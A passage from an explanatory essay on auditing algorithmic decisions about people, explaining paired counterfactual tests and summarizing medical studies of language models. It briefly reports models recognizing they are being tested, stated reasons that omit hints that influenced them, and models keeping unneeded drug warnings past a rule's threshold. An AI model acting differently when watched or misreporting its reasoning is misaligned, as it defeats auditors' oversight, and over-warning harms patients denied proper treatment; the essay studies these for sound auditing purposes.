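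| Eidelson | Give due weight to the person's choices and leave room for change | Yes, unless age crowds out what he has chosen |
| Jorgensen | Use public predictors that people can control, with fair burdens | No |
| Bjerring and Busch | Nothing directly, but they give reason to prefer facts he would recognize as relevant | Probably, since age belongs to his life story |
| Thomson | Rely on facts causally connected with what it predicts | Only if youth helps to cause reoffending |
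| Enoch and colleagues | Give an output that would probably differ if the truth did | Not by itself |

Eidelson holds that respect for individuals never requires leaving out a true and relevant fact, while Jorgensen holds that it often does. No tool can satisfy both if age improves its predictions. Better engineering won't remove the conflict, because the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of a prediction that is right on average. The law has not settled it either, since *Manhart* and *Loomis* differ on the use of sex.

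Language models bring out another conflict, between using all the relevant information and being transparent. Because such a model is not limited to listed facts, it is better placed than a fixed-input score to use that information and to give answers that depend on the truth. For the same reason, nobody can publish a complete list of what will count, so a defendant cannot arrange his life to avoid a predictor that the model first treats as important when it reads his file. A short public score meets Jorgensen's demand for transparency much more easily, but it leaves out unlisted facts.

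A court could try to combine the two by letting unlisted facts lower a score but never raise it. Defendants would then know what could count against them and could still bring up anything in their favor, as *Lockett* requires in capital cases. Jorgensen is wary of granting leniency by algorithm because the benefits tend to go to people who were already better off. That could happen here too, since a defendant with a good lawyer will have more favorable facts in the file for the model to read.

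## How to test whether an output responds to the facts of a case

Adding favorable facts to a file helps a defendant only if the model responds to them. A regulator can check this without seeing inside the model by giving it edited copies of one file and comparing the answers. In language-processing research, where the idea originated, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing models on small groups of nearly identical items and giving credit only when a model gets the whole group right. For decisions about people, the test has six steps, and the hip-fracture patient's insurer can serve as the example for each.

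### Step 1: Work out from the rule which facts matter

The auditor starts with the governing rule and writes down which facts change the decision, and in which direction. Hou, Liu and colleagues did this for published drug advice in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026). For each recommendation, they recorded the drug, the patients it covers, the facts it depends on, the action and any exceptions, and they checked every entry against the source. Under one rule, doctors should reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. It follows that a patient at 25 needs the lower dose and a patient at 52 does not, so nobody has to rely on an impression of the patient.

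For the nursing stay, daily intravenous injections are a reason to keep paying because Medicare's rule counts them as skilled nursing. When the injections end, that reason no longer applies. The nurse's note about coughing is less useful for testing because the rule does not say how much trouble with swallowing is enough. It can still test the direction of the model's response, since adding the note should not make the model more likely to stop payment.

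### Step 2: Change one fact that matters

The auditor then writes several versions of the file. In every version it is day 16 and the tool has predicted a stay of 17 days.

| Version | What the file says | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | She walks safely with a frame and needs no daily skilled care | Stop payment |
| B | As A, but a doctor has ordered daily intravenous injections until day 24 | Keep paying |
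| C | As B, but on day 15 the doctor replaced the injections with tablets | Stop payment |
| D | As A, with a different surname | Stop payment |
| E | As B, but the report on similar patients gives an average stay of 12 days | Keep paying |
| F | As A, plus a line saying that the walking scores belong to her roommate | Do not stop yet; get her own scores |

Versions A and B test whether the insurer departs from its habit of stopping payment on the predicted day when it should. Version C is the withdrawal case for the opposite habit, paying whenever a chart mentions injections. The chart in C still mentions injections but no longer gives a reason to pay, so a model that reacts to the word will get B right and C wrong.

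The auditor should give the model each version separately, as in the tests by Hou and colleagues, because a model given both can detect the difference and infer what the tester wants. The auditor should also enter the edited chart at the point where real charts enter the system. If the insurer's software summarizes charts before the model processes them, a test that starts with the summary will miss any facts the software dropped.

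### Step 3: Change something that should not matter

Version D changes only the surname, so the decision should stay the same. But any edit also changes the wording, and language models can react to wording alone. Yang, Levy and Goldberg (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore recommend comparing the effect of such an edit with the effect of edits that preserve the meaning. They applied this comparison to a medical dataset on which earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to patients' demographics and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

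Suppose a new surname changes 6 decisions in 100 and a harmless rewording changes 5. The difference is weak evidence of bias against the surname, although the insurer still has to fix the model's sensitivity to phrasing. The same comparison helps in step 2. If adding the injections changes no more decisions than rewording does, we can't conclude that the model responds to injections.

### Step 4: Change only the information about other people

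Version E differs from version B only in the report on similar patients. The answer should be the same for both, because the order for daily injections settles the question under the rule.

When the patient's own facts leave room for doubt, other patients' records should affect the estimate. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 95 percent of similar patients were ready to leave, and a cough lowered this patient's chance of being ready to 86 percent. If the auditor changes the 95 percent to 80, the odds that a patient with a cough is ready fall from 19:3 to 4:3, or a 57 percent chance. The model fails the test if its estimate stays at 86 percent, because the new figure had no effect, or if it drops to 20 percent, because the effect was too large.

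Past decisions need a separate version of the test because they show what reviewers decided, which is poor evidence of what patients needed. Ten earlier denials, for example, are weak evidence of what those ten patients needed and even weaker evidence of what the current patient needs.

### Step 5: Add a decisive fact that no form asks for

Hardly any form has a box for recording that scores belong to someone else. But if the walking scores are the roommate's, the evidence that the patient has recovered is gone. Any human reviewer would see that, and Version F tests whether the system's output reflects it.

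The test needs a second version in which the line says that the roommate's *lunch menus* are in the file by mistake. This is just as odd but makes no difference to coverage. A model that delays the decision in both versions is reacting to anything odd, and an insurer could not use it because most charts contain something odd.

People with no tie to the developer should write these lines, keep them secret, and replace them for each audit. Once a line is public, the developer can train the model on it or add a field for it. A fixed-input score with no suitable field will always fail this step, so the auditor can skip the step for that score.

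### Step 6: Run every version several times

A language model can give different answers to the same file. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, but that does not always eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two older OpenAI models changed their verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. The rates were 13.3 and 13.9 percent at temperature 1, and 2.8 and 7.9 percent at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists likely causes of the remaining variation, such as providers processing requests in batches of varying size. It recommends running each item at least five times and separately reporting the share of items on which the verdict ever changes and how often it changes on those items.

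Suppose an auditor runs each version 20 times. If the model continues payment 3 times in A and 17 times in B, it is responding to the facts. If the counts are 9 and 11, the difference could easily be chance. Yet at those rates, an auditor who ran each version only once would have a 0.55 × 0.55 = 30 percent chance of seeing the model correctly stop payment in A and continue it in B.

A model can reach the same decision every time even when its reasoning varies. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested a model on 100 contested cases where it had to approve or remove something, running each case 1,000 times at a low temperature. The decision never changed within a case, but the reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half the cases.

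### Scoring the pairs

Take *N* pairs, each with a triggering case, in which a rule or warning applies, and a withdrawal case, in which it does not. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the model gets the triggering case of pair *i* right and 0 if not, and let *bᵢ* be the same for the withdrawal case. Then:

- accuracy on triggering cases: *A* = (1/*N*) Σ *aᵢ*
- accuracy on withdrawal cases: *B* = (1/*N*) Σ *bᵢ*
- accuracy on whole pairs: *P* = (1/*N*) Σ *aᵢbᵢ*
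- rate of keeping the old answer: *K* = (pairs with *aᵢ* = 1 in which the model gives the same answer again) / Σ *aᵢ*

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure like *K* for diagnoses, called the "bias trap rate." It leaves out pairs that the model got wrong from the start, so it does not count ignorance of the disease as a failure to change the answer. If only two answers are possible, *K* equals 1 − *P*/*A*. If there are more, a model can also switch from the old answer to a new wrong one. *K* does not count that as a failure, so *K* should always be reported with *P*.

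Suppose a model tells every patient on tramadol to take a lower dose. On 100 pairs of patients, it is right about the 100 whose kidney function calls for a lower dose and wrong about the other 100.

| Model | Triggering cases | Withdrawal cases | Average | Whole pairs | Keeps old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
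| Often forgets to withdraw | 90% | 60% | 75% | 54% | 40% |

The first two models have the same average. If the test had contained 180 triggering cases and 20 withdrawal cases, the model that always warns would have scored 90 percent. Ordinary test sets can be this unbalanced, because the usual rule fits most people.

Accuracy on whole pairs can add little information to the separate accuracies on the two members. In the last row, it equals 0.90 × 0.60, as expected when mistakes on the two members are unrelated. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found the same pattern with real models on published pairs. On one set, DeepSeek got 87.7 percent of pairs right, and the product of its two accuracies was 87.9 percent. An auditor should therefore report *A* and *B* separately, with their product beside *P*.

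A fact can also move a model's probability without changing its decision. In one example from *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a buyer wants the price plus shipping to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. With one shipping fee the total is 500.83, and with another it is 500.85. The model Perplexity Decider put the chance that the offer qualified at 86 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second. The probability correctly fell, but the model still approved both offers. Across 2,400 pairs, it ranked the two cases correctly 92.3 percent of the time but answered both correctly only 74.1 percent of the time, which is the figure that matters to a person waiting for a decision.

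Tools that predict a number need other measures. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test to the nursing stay. The researchers changed one item at a time in 1,001 notes on intensive-care patients, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, and had models predict how long the patient would stay. The models chose among four ranges of length, and the researchers calculated an expected stay by multiplying each range's probability by its average length and summing the results. They then counted how often the expected stay moved in the right direction and checked whether it kept rising as the vital sign got worse.

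In the hip-fracture example, suppose short, medium and long stays average 10, 17 and 30 days. Without the note about coughing, a model assigns these ranges probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the expected stay is 18.2 days. With the note, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the expected stay is 21.5 days. "Medium" is the most likely range both times, so a test that only counts changed answers would miss an increase of more than three days.

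### People whose score cannot change

With a fixed-input score, an auditor can also search for people whom the model will turn down whatever they do. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls this recourse verification. The auditor lists every combination of entries that a person could reach, called the "reachable set", and runs the model on all of them. If every combination leads to a refusal, the person has a fixed prediction.

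Their invented example has 150 borrowers and two fields: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Either can change from no to yes but never back. Of the 42 repeat applicants aged 60 or older, 27 did not repay, so the most accurate model rejects all 42. None of them can leave the group, including the 15 who would have repaid.

In a real credit dataset, Kothari and colleagues found that 22 percent of the people one model rejected had fixed predictions. The figure was 31 percent for another model with about the same accuracy, so a lender could reduce the problem by choosing the first. A search for fixed predictions has to account for facts that change together, since an applicant who adds five years of account history also gets five years older. When a simpler method ignored most such links, about 99 percent of rejected applicants appeared to have a way to approval,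 but for many of them that way was not available.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, ask which single field could help. The score for field *j* is the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval:

*μⱼ*(*x*) = (reachable changes to field *j* that lead to approval) / (all reachable changes to field *j*)

An applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or none brings approval, but cutting them to one does not, so loans score 2/3 because two of the three possible cuts work. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and they often pick these with standard methods that measure how much each field contributed to the model's score. On the credit data, 77 percent of the explanations from one such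 method and 93 percent from another named no field that could have changed the result by itself. Cheon and colleagues also found a case where the model responded to income in the wrong direction. The applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, by changing income alone, could get approval only by earning less.

Checking only the people in a dataset can miss people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches whole regions of possible people, for use on scores that add up weighted fields. Lawless and colleagues examined a Pennsylvania sentencing score using only its published formula, without data on defendants. They held age and sex fixed, let every criminal history entry vary, and found groups that could never get a low-risk rating. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues,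 2025) identifies one of these groups as males under 21, and notes that no one had noticed this even though experts had scrutinized the score and outsiders had audited it.

That 2025 work extends the test to any model by sampling possible changes. If at least 10 percent of the changes would alter the result, the chance that 29 random samples all fail to alter it is at most 0.9²⁹, or under 5 percent. So after 29 failures, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of the changes would alter the result. The number of samples must exceed log *α* / log(1 − *τ*), where *τ* is the share to rule out and *α* is the accepted risk of error. Using a stricter limit of 1 percent on New York data, the researchers found that 17.3 percent of the people their model predicted to be rearrested would have got the same prediction with their criminal history erased. Nobody can erase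 past arrests, but the result shows that the model's predictions for these people rested on other fields, mainly age at release and drug abuse. Where people dispute which facts can change, the researchers advise repeating the test under each assumption.

Developers can also train models to have this property. *CERBO* (2026) trains gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model, so that a share of the people the model rejects, chosen by the developer, can provably change the outcome.

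For the nursing stay, the same search can vary facts that could be true of the patient instead of actions she could take, since she cannot choose her symptoms. The auditor holds her age, sex and diagnosis fixed and varies all the clinical entries. If no combination changes the result, nothing a nurse recorded could have made a difference. Finding a combination that does is only weak reassurance, because it may involve the wrong facts, and a fact with no field in the system still cannot affect the result.

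### How a test can mislead

Some edited files describe patients who could not exist. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues change one vital sign and leave the rest of the note alone, so a test could cut systolic blood pressure, which should be the higher of the two readings, to 65 while the diastolic reading stays at 75. If a model gives a strange answer to such a file, it may be responding reasonably to contradictory facts.

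Version B has a similar problem. A patient on daily injections normally also has an infection, a fever, laboratory results and a doctor's order. The file looks wrong if the auditor adds only the injections, but if the auditor adds everything, nobody can tell which part changed the answer. Because the rule is about the treatment, the auditor can put the infection and the fever in both versions and change only whether the doctor prescribes injections or tablets.

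Language models write such cases quickly but often get them wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to change 150 medical questions just enough to alter the right answer. Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid, and the most common fault was a plausible edit that left the right answer unchanged. Checking the cases can fix this. In *MedEinst*, a language model rewrote cases using a database of diseases, three other models screened the results, and four physicians then approved 96.1 percent of a sample of 1,500 pairs. The physicians' review is important because, as *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns, models that do the checking may keep the items that other models also find easy.

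People also disagree about the right answers. Hou and colleagues' reviewers initially agreed 85.3 percent of the time on whether a question was valid, and the team dropped questions that stayed unresolved after discussion. This makes the scoring fair but the test easier than real work, where reviewers can't discard the hard files. An insurance auditor could have several clinicians answer each case separately before any model sees it, and put the cases they disagree on in a separate set. For those cases, the auditor would check whether the model flags them as uncertain and refers them to a person.

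A model may also find a shortcut. If every withdrawal case contains the words "no longer", a program that searches for those words will pass. Zhuang and colleagues checked their cases for such clues, and in one task a program that looked only at the format of a request still got 91.7 percent of items right. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of any behavioral test. The studies it reviews reach different conclusions about how much recognition changes what models do. Mixing edited copies of real charts into the ordinary workload, with a safeguard so that nobody acts on them, makes recognition less likely.

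A model's written reasons don't prove that its answer responds to the facts. Hou and colleagues observed that models sometimes mention a changed fact and keep the old answer anyway. *Position* (2026) describes a better use of reasons, which is to change the factor given as decisive and check whether the answer changes. If the stated reason for continuing to pay is the injections, the auditor removes them from the case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that stated reasons do help predict what a model will do in related cases, and that for the best models these reasons corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But reliability varies by model. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate at which models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them differed by 50 percentage points between the best and the worst.

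### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass every pair and still weigh facts badly. For example, a model that treats a mild cough as seriously as pneumonia will get all the pneumonia cases right, so those cases won't reveal that it gives coughing far too much weight. The auditor can add a series in which the patient coughs once, then at every meal, then develops pneumonia from inhaled food, and check that the answers change in that order. To check whether they change by the right amount, the auditor needs records of what happened to patients with each problem.

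The pairs also don't test whether the patient got a hearing. To check that, the auditor has to look at notices, deadlines and who reads the replies.

If a model handles 59 randomly chosen facts correctly, the sampling formula implies that it probably fails on fewer than 5 percent of the facts in the pool they came from. The test doesn't measure how the model handles facts that nobody thought to put in the pool. An auditor can add facts from appeals that patients won, since the first decisions in those cases missed something that mattered, but this won't add the facts of patients who never appealed.

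## Experiments that change the facts of medical cases

Medicine suits paired tests because published guidance often states exactly which facts a decision depends on. Hou and colleagues used such guidance to build MedPIC-Bench, a set of 467 multiple-choice questions about drug safety, and tested 28 language models on it in 2026. The patient's details are fixed in 284 questions, and in the other 183 the researchers changed a fact that decides whether a rule applies, such as the patient's age, kidney function or another illness. A model got credit for a question only if it picked every right option and no wrong one.

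The 28 models averaged 63.6 percent on the fixed cases and 45.1 percent on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. The two sets contain different questions, so part of the drop could be due to the changed cases being harder. The scores on 89 linked pairs are better evidence, because the two patients in a pair differ in the fact that matters and in little else. The average model got both patients right in 20.0 percent of pairs, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 48.3 percent.

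The table gives results for some of the models. "Raising" is accuracy on cases where a warning applies, and "withdrawing" is accuracy on cases where it no longer does.

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Raising | Withdrawing | Whole pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 56.8% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
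| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

With 89 pairs, the standard error of a pair score is about 5 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's lower score is only weak evidence that it performs worse than the older GPT-5.

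### Raising and withdrawing a warning

Twenty-five of the 28 models were better at raising warnings than at withdrawing them. Random errors can't explain this difference, because they would affect both kinds of answer equally often.

One of the withdrawal cases uses the tramadol rule, under which older adults need a lower dose if their creatinine clearance is below 30. The patient is a 73-year-old man whose chronic back pain has not responded to milder painkillers, and his clearance is 52. The question is which drug needs a lower dose because of his kidneys, and the options are acetaminophen, codeine, hydrocodone, tramadol and "None of the above". Since 52 is above the threshold, the right answer is "None of the above".

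Lingshu-32B, a medical model, cited the clearance of 52 and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then added that patients with moderate kidney impairment should take less tramadol to keep the drug from accumulating, and gave tramadol as its final answer. It had applied a general caution about tramadol and kidneys instead of the rule's threshold. A doctor who followed this advice would give a man whose pain is already out of control less tramadol than the rule allows.

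Hou and colleagues found that models did best when a simple fact about the patient triggers a familiar warning. Average accuracy on changed cases was 84.5 percent when the fact was pregnancy, but 30.0 percent for rules that depend on the patient having some other condition. Medical models in particular often applied a rule beyond its threshold, missed an exception or recommended a stronger action than the rule did. The experiment can't confirm the cause, but a likely one is that medical writing constantly repeats warnings and seldom discusses the patients they don't apply to. A model can give a familiar warning based on the drug's name alone, but it has to use the patient's details to recognize that the warning doesn't apply.

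Another possible explanation is that the model tends to avoid "None of the above," which is the right answer in many withdrawal cases. It would then fail those cases for a reason unrelated to the patient. Asking a yes-or-no question about one drug at a time would help separate the two explanations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at withdrawing warnings than at raising them, which suggests the weakness is not inherent in language models. The other two exceptions were small medical models that did badly at both.

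### Reasons that mention the fact

Hou and colleagues also read the explanations that models gave when they failed to withdraw a warning. The model mentioned the changed fact in 85.6 percent of these failures and chose the same drug as before in 69.8 percent, so it must have done both in at least 55 percent.

A denial letter could likewise cite the hip-fracture patient's cough even if the cough had no effect on the denial, so such a letter is weak evidence that the insurer based its decision on her own chart.

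Some of these explanations were more useful than the answers that followed them. Lingshu-32B, for example, reached the right conclusion about the man with back pain in its reasoning, then gave a different answer. A hospital could use software to compare the reasoning with the final answer and send contradictions to a pharmacist, but this would catch only the failures in which the right conclusion appears in the reasoning.

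### Keeping the typical diagnosis

Diagnosis has fewer explicit thresholds than drug safety, so test designers need another way to decide how a changed fact should affect the answer. For *MedEinst*, Chen and colleagues started with 226,814 patient records covering 49 diseases. They kept records in which the probability of the correct diagnosis was within half a percentage point of its closest rival's. A language model then replaced the facts that favored the correct diagnosis with facts typical of the rival and left the rest of the case unchanged. Other models screened the resulting pairs, and 5,383 remained.

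In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the original, he and a relative have both had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The edited version replaces his earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein, which makes a clot in the lung the right diagnosis, although his family history still suggests a collapsed lung. The model that Chen and colleagues used for their illustration diagnosed a collapsed lung in both versions.

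Chen and colleagues tested 15 language models, two existing systems of cooperating agents, and an agent system of their own. Their main measure is how often a model that got the original case right kept its old answer on the changed case. This does not show what happened in the remaining pairs, but that can be calculated from the published rates. The counts below are per 100 pairs, rounded.

| Model | Original right | Edited case also right | Kept old diagnosis | Switched to another wrong one | Rate of keeping |
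|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 16 | 28 | 10 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 11 | 33 | 10 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 43% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 | 66% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and so are more likely to miss evidence against them. GPT-5 did keep the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each model correctly diagnosed about 29 percent of the edited cases whose originals it had got right. Claude more often switched from the old diagnosis to a third one that was also wrong. These results give little reason to prefer a weaker model.

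The low scores on the original cases are less damning than they look, because Chen and colleagues chose records with two almost equally probable diagnoses, and even an excellent doctor would often pick the wrong one. This selection of records also makes the failures on the edited cases look worse, because the edit adds evidence for one of the two diagnoses.

In more than 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, the explanation left out the decisive fact. In the rest, the explanation included the fact but either analyzed it too little or made up a mechanism to fit it to the old diagnosis. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these categories, and human experts checked a subset. If the sorting is roughly right, a reminder to read the whole file would address only the first kind of error.

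### One number in a long chart

A fact may affect a model's answer less in a real chart than in a short exam question. Experiments by Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues on intensive-care notes allow a direct comparison, because each patient had both a full admission note and a short template that listed only the vital signs and demographic details. The researchers made 166,731 edits, each to one vital sign or one demographic detail, and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B.

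| Average of eight models, edits to vital signs | Short template | Full note |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of death or survival flipped | 21.9% | 4.4% |
| Risk of death moved in the right direction | 87.9% | 67.1% |
| Predicted length of stay changed category | 29.0% | 3.4% |
| Expected stay moved in the right direction | 81.0% | 65.2% |

A full note contains other evidence about how ill the patient is, so one faster heartbeat should often leave the prediction unchanged, and the smaller number of flips is not a failure in itself. It is harder to excuse that, with full notes, about a third of the edits that should have raised or lowered the predicted risk of death did not move it the right way.

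Some of that third may come from the scoring, because Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues treat very low and very high readings as equally serious, although they can mean different things for a particular patient. An edited reading may also contradict the rest of the note. Even so, the comparison shows a risk in testing an insurer's model on two-line summaries and then running it on whole charts, because the nurse's sentence about coughing could change the answer in the test and have no effect in practice.

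The models also predicted length of stay poorly. Each of the four ranges held about a quarter of the patients, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With full notes, the models averaged 29 percent. A model's predictions can therefore change in a mostly sensible direction when a patient's facts change, yet be only slightly more accurate than guessing.

### Unfamiliar facts and new findings

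In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions meant to trigger a familiar answer that the facts rule out. In one, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner, which normally raises the fear of bleeding in the brain. In another, which involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

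Five physicians averaged 66 percent. The best models tested did worse, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52 percent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50, and o1 at 48. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and treated agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. By that measure the models were overconfident, since they often repeated the same wrong answer.

These questions have no unedited versions to compare them with, so a wrong answer could come from ignorance or a misreading as well as from habit. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping only questions that at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer. They also wrote the questions to exploit what they took to be a weakness of language models, which somewhat biases the comparison with physicians against the models. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, the physicians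 averaged 36 percent and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 percent.

In 53 of the questions, one option was to seek more information. Any system that reviews coverage needs to be able to do this, for example when the walking scores in a patient's chart turn out to be a roommate's. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports a related weakness in a newer test of 21 models, which were getting better at diagnosis with comprehensive information but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing.

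Medical educators have long used script concordance tests to examine how far a new finding should shift a judgment. Suppose a doctor suspects that the hip-fracture patient has a swallowing disorder, and then learns that she coughs when she drinks, or that she has lost her glasses. The test-taker decides whether each finding should strengthen the suspicion, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and is scored against experts' answers.

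McCoy and colleagues published a set of 750 such questions in 2025, drawn from ten collections in several countries. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier report on the project, covers four models, of which GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6 percent. The published study covered ten models. *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, reports that OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8 percent, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9, o1-preview at 58.2, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.1. The models that reason at length before answering matched or outperformed medical students on several of the exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

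Models typically overreacted to new findings here, whereas they underreacted in the drug and diagnosis pairs. They too often answered that a finding made a diagnosis *much* more or less likely, and they often gave weight to findings that should have changed nothing. The format may explain the difference. In a script concordance question, the model is told the new finding and asked how it affects the diagnosis, whereas in a paired test it has to pick out the relevant fact from the file. If so, an insurer's model could react too little to the nurse's note when given the whole chart and too much when asked about the note directly.

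Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because the right size of a shift depends on frequencies that a panel can only estimate.

### Facts that should make no difference

Other researchers have added facts that should not change the answer. In September 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported a test of this kind on six models, including GPT-4o mini, MiniMax M2.5 and MedGemma 27B. The researchers put a sentence about the patient's sex and race before each of 150 exam questions and compared each answer with the answer to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3 percent).

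That figure is a weak measure of bias. The medical questions ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed by chance, and the researchers do not subtract those changes. Their template also produced nonsense, such as a file whose opening sentence describes the patient first as a white man of 45 and then as a woman of 25. A model that answers differently after reading this may be reacting to the contradiction. The rates for the six models range from 16.0 to 59.3 percent and average 36 percent. This average should match the overall figure, because each model faced the same number of comparisons, but it does not.

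*Beyond Accuracy* also counts 3,128 signs of stereotyping in the models' explanations. GPT-4o mini identified all of them, and no clinician checked its judgments. They could help a hospital decide which explanations to review first, but they don't establish how common stereotyping is.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). Emergency departments in the United States commonly sort patients on a five-level scale, with 1 the most urgent. The researchers had ten openly available models assign levels to 352 visits by children, then added one line to each file about a detail such as language, insurance, housing or time of arrival. They turned off random word choice and checked that repeated runs agreed. They excluded one model because it gave identical answers across five runs for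 under 4 percent of patients.

The instructions told the models not to use race, language, insurance and many other details, but the models still used them. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 16.02 percent of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 40.75 percent and MedGemma-27B-IT in 41.18 percent. Some of the added lines could matter medically, such as one saying that an ambulance crew had called ahead. But GPT-OSS-120B also changed its answer for more than half of the lines about race and language.

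Much of this seems to come from adding any line at all. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 19.03 percent of the time when the added line said that the family spoke English, and 25.85 percent when it said that they needed an interpreter. Only the difference of about 7 percentage points could come from the language itself. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, since a simple count of changed answers would not isolate that difference.

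The direction of the changes is more informative. With the line about English, the model moved 14.20 percent of the children to a less urgent level and 4.83 percent to a more urgent one. With the line about an interpreter, it moved 8.81 percent down and 17.05 percent up. So the content of the line mattered, and here the model tended to assign more urgent levels to children whose families needed an interpreter. Moving a child up can also do harm, since it may make another child wait longer.

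### Whether better models, training or prompts help

Newer models sometimes do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20.2 percent of the drug-safety pairs fully right, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48.3 percent. But progress is not steady, as the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 show, and size alone does not reliably predict performance. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relation between a model's size and how often it kept the old diagnosis. In the triage audit, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was slightly less stable than the 7-billion-parameter version when the added line was about race or language.

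All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026, so the scores do not measure the models a hospital or insurer could buy today. Anyone who deploys a newer model has to test it on the paired cases, because ordinary medical exams cannot predict the results. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) discusses a study in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some clinical reasoning tasks. Yet the same model scored below GPT-4o on the script concordance questions.

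Training on medical text has mixed effects. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, got 23.6 percent of the drug-safety pairs right, while Gemma 3 27B, a closely related general model, got 5.6 percent. MedGemma was still right more than twice as often when raising warnings as when withdrawing them. Across all 28 models, the medical ones averaged 38.3 percent on changed cases and the openly available general ones averaged 45.5 percent, although the two groups also differ in size and design.

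Training on the decision itself looks more promising. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 cases labeled with the triage levels nurses assigned, plus a small set of cases written by experts. The share of answers that changed when a line was added to the case fell from 16.02 to 5.27 percent.

A model could reach a low figure like this by ignoring everything added to the file, so the researchers also added facts that should make a case more urgent. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model moved every child to a more urgent level, while the untrained model moved 85.80 percent. For severe pain, the trained model moved 89.77 percent and the untrained model 63.92 percent. The training had made the model less sensitive to irrelevant facts and more sensitive to relevant ones, as individualized assessment requires.

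Some problems remained. Adding a line about a busy night or weekend made the trained model rate 10.51 percent of the children as less urgent, although crowding doesn't change how sick a child is. The model was stable on 245 cases in the style of the official triage handbook, but its training had included 245 handbook-style cases, so that check may not be independent. The seizure and the severe pain are emergencies that any triage course covers, so they don't show how the model would handle a decisive fact that is rare in its training data.

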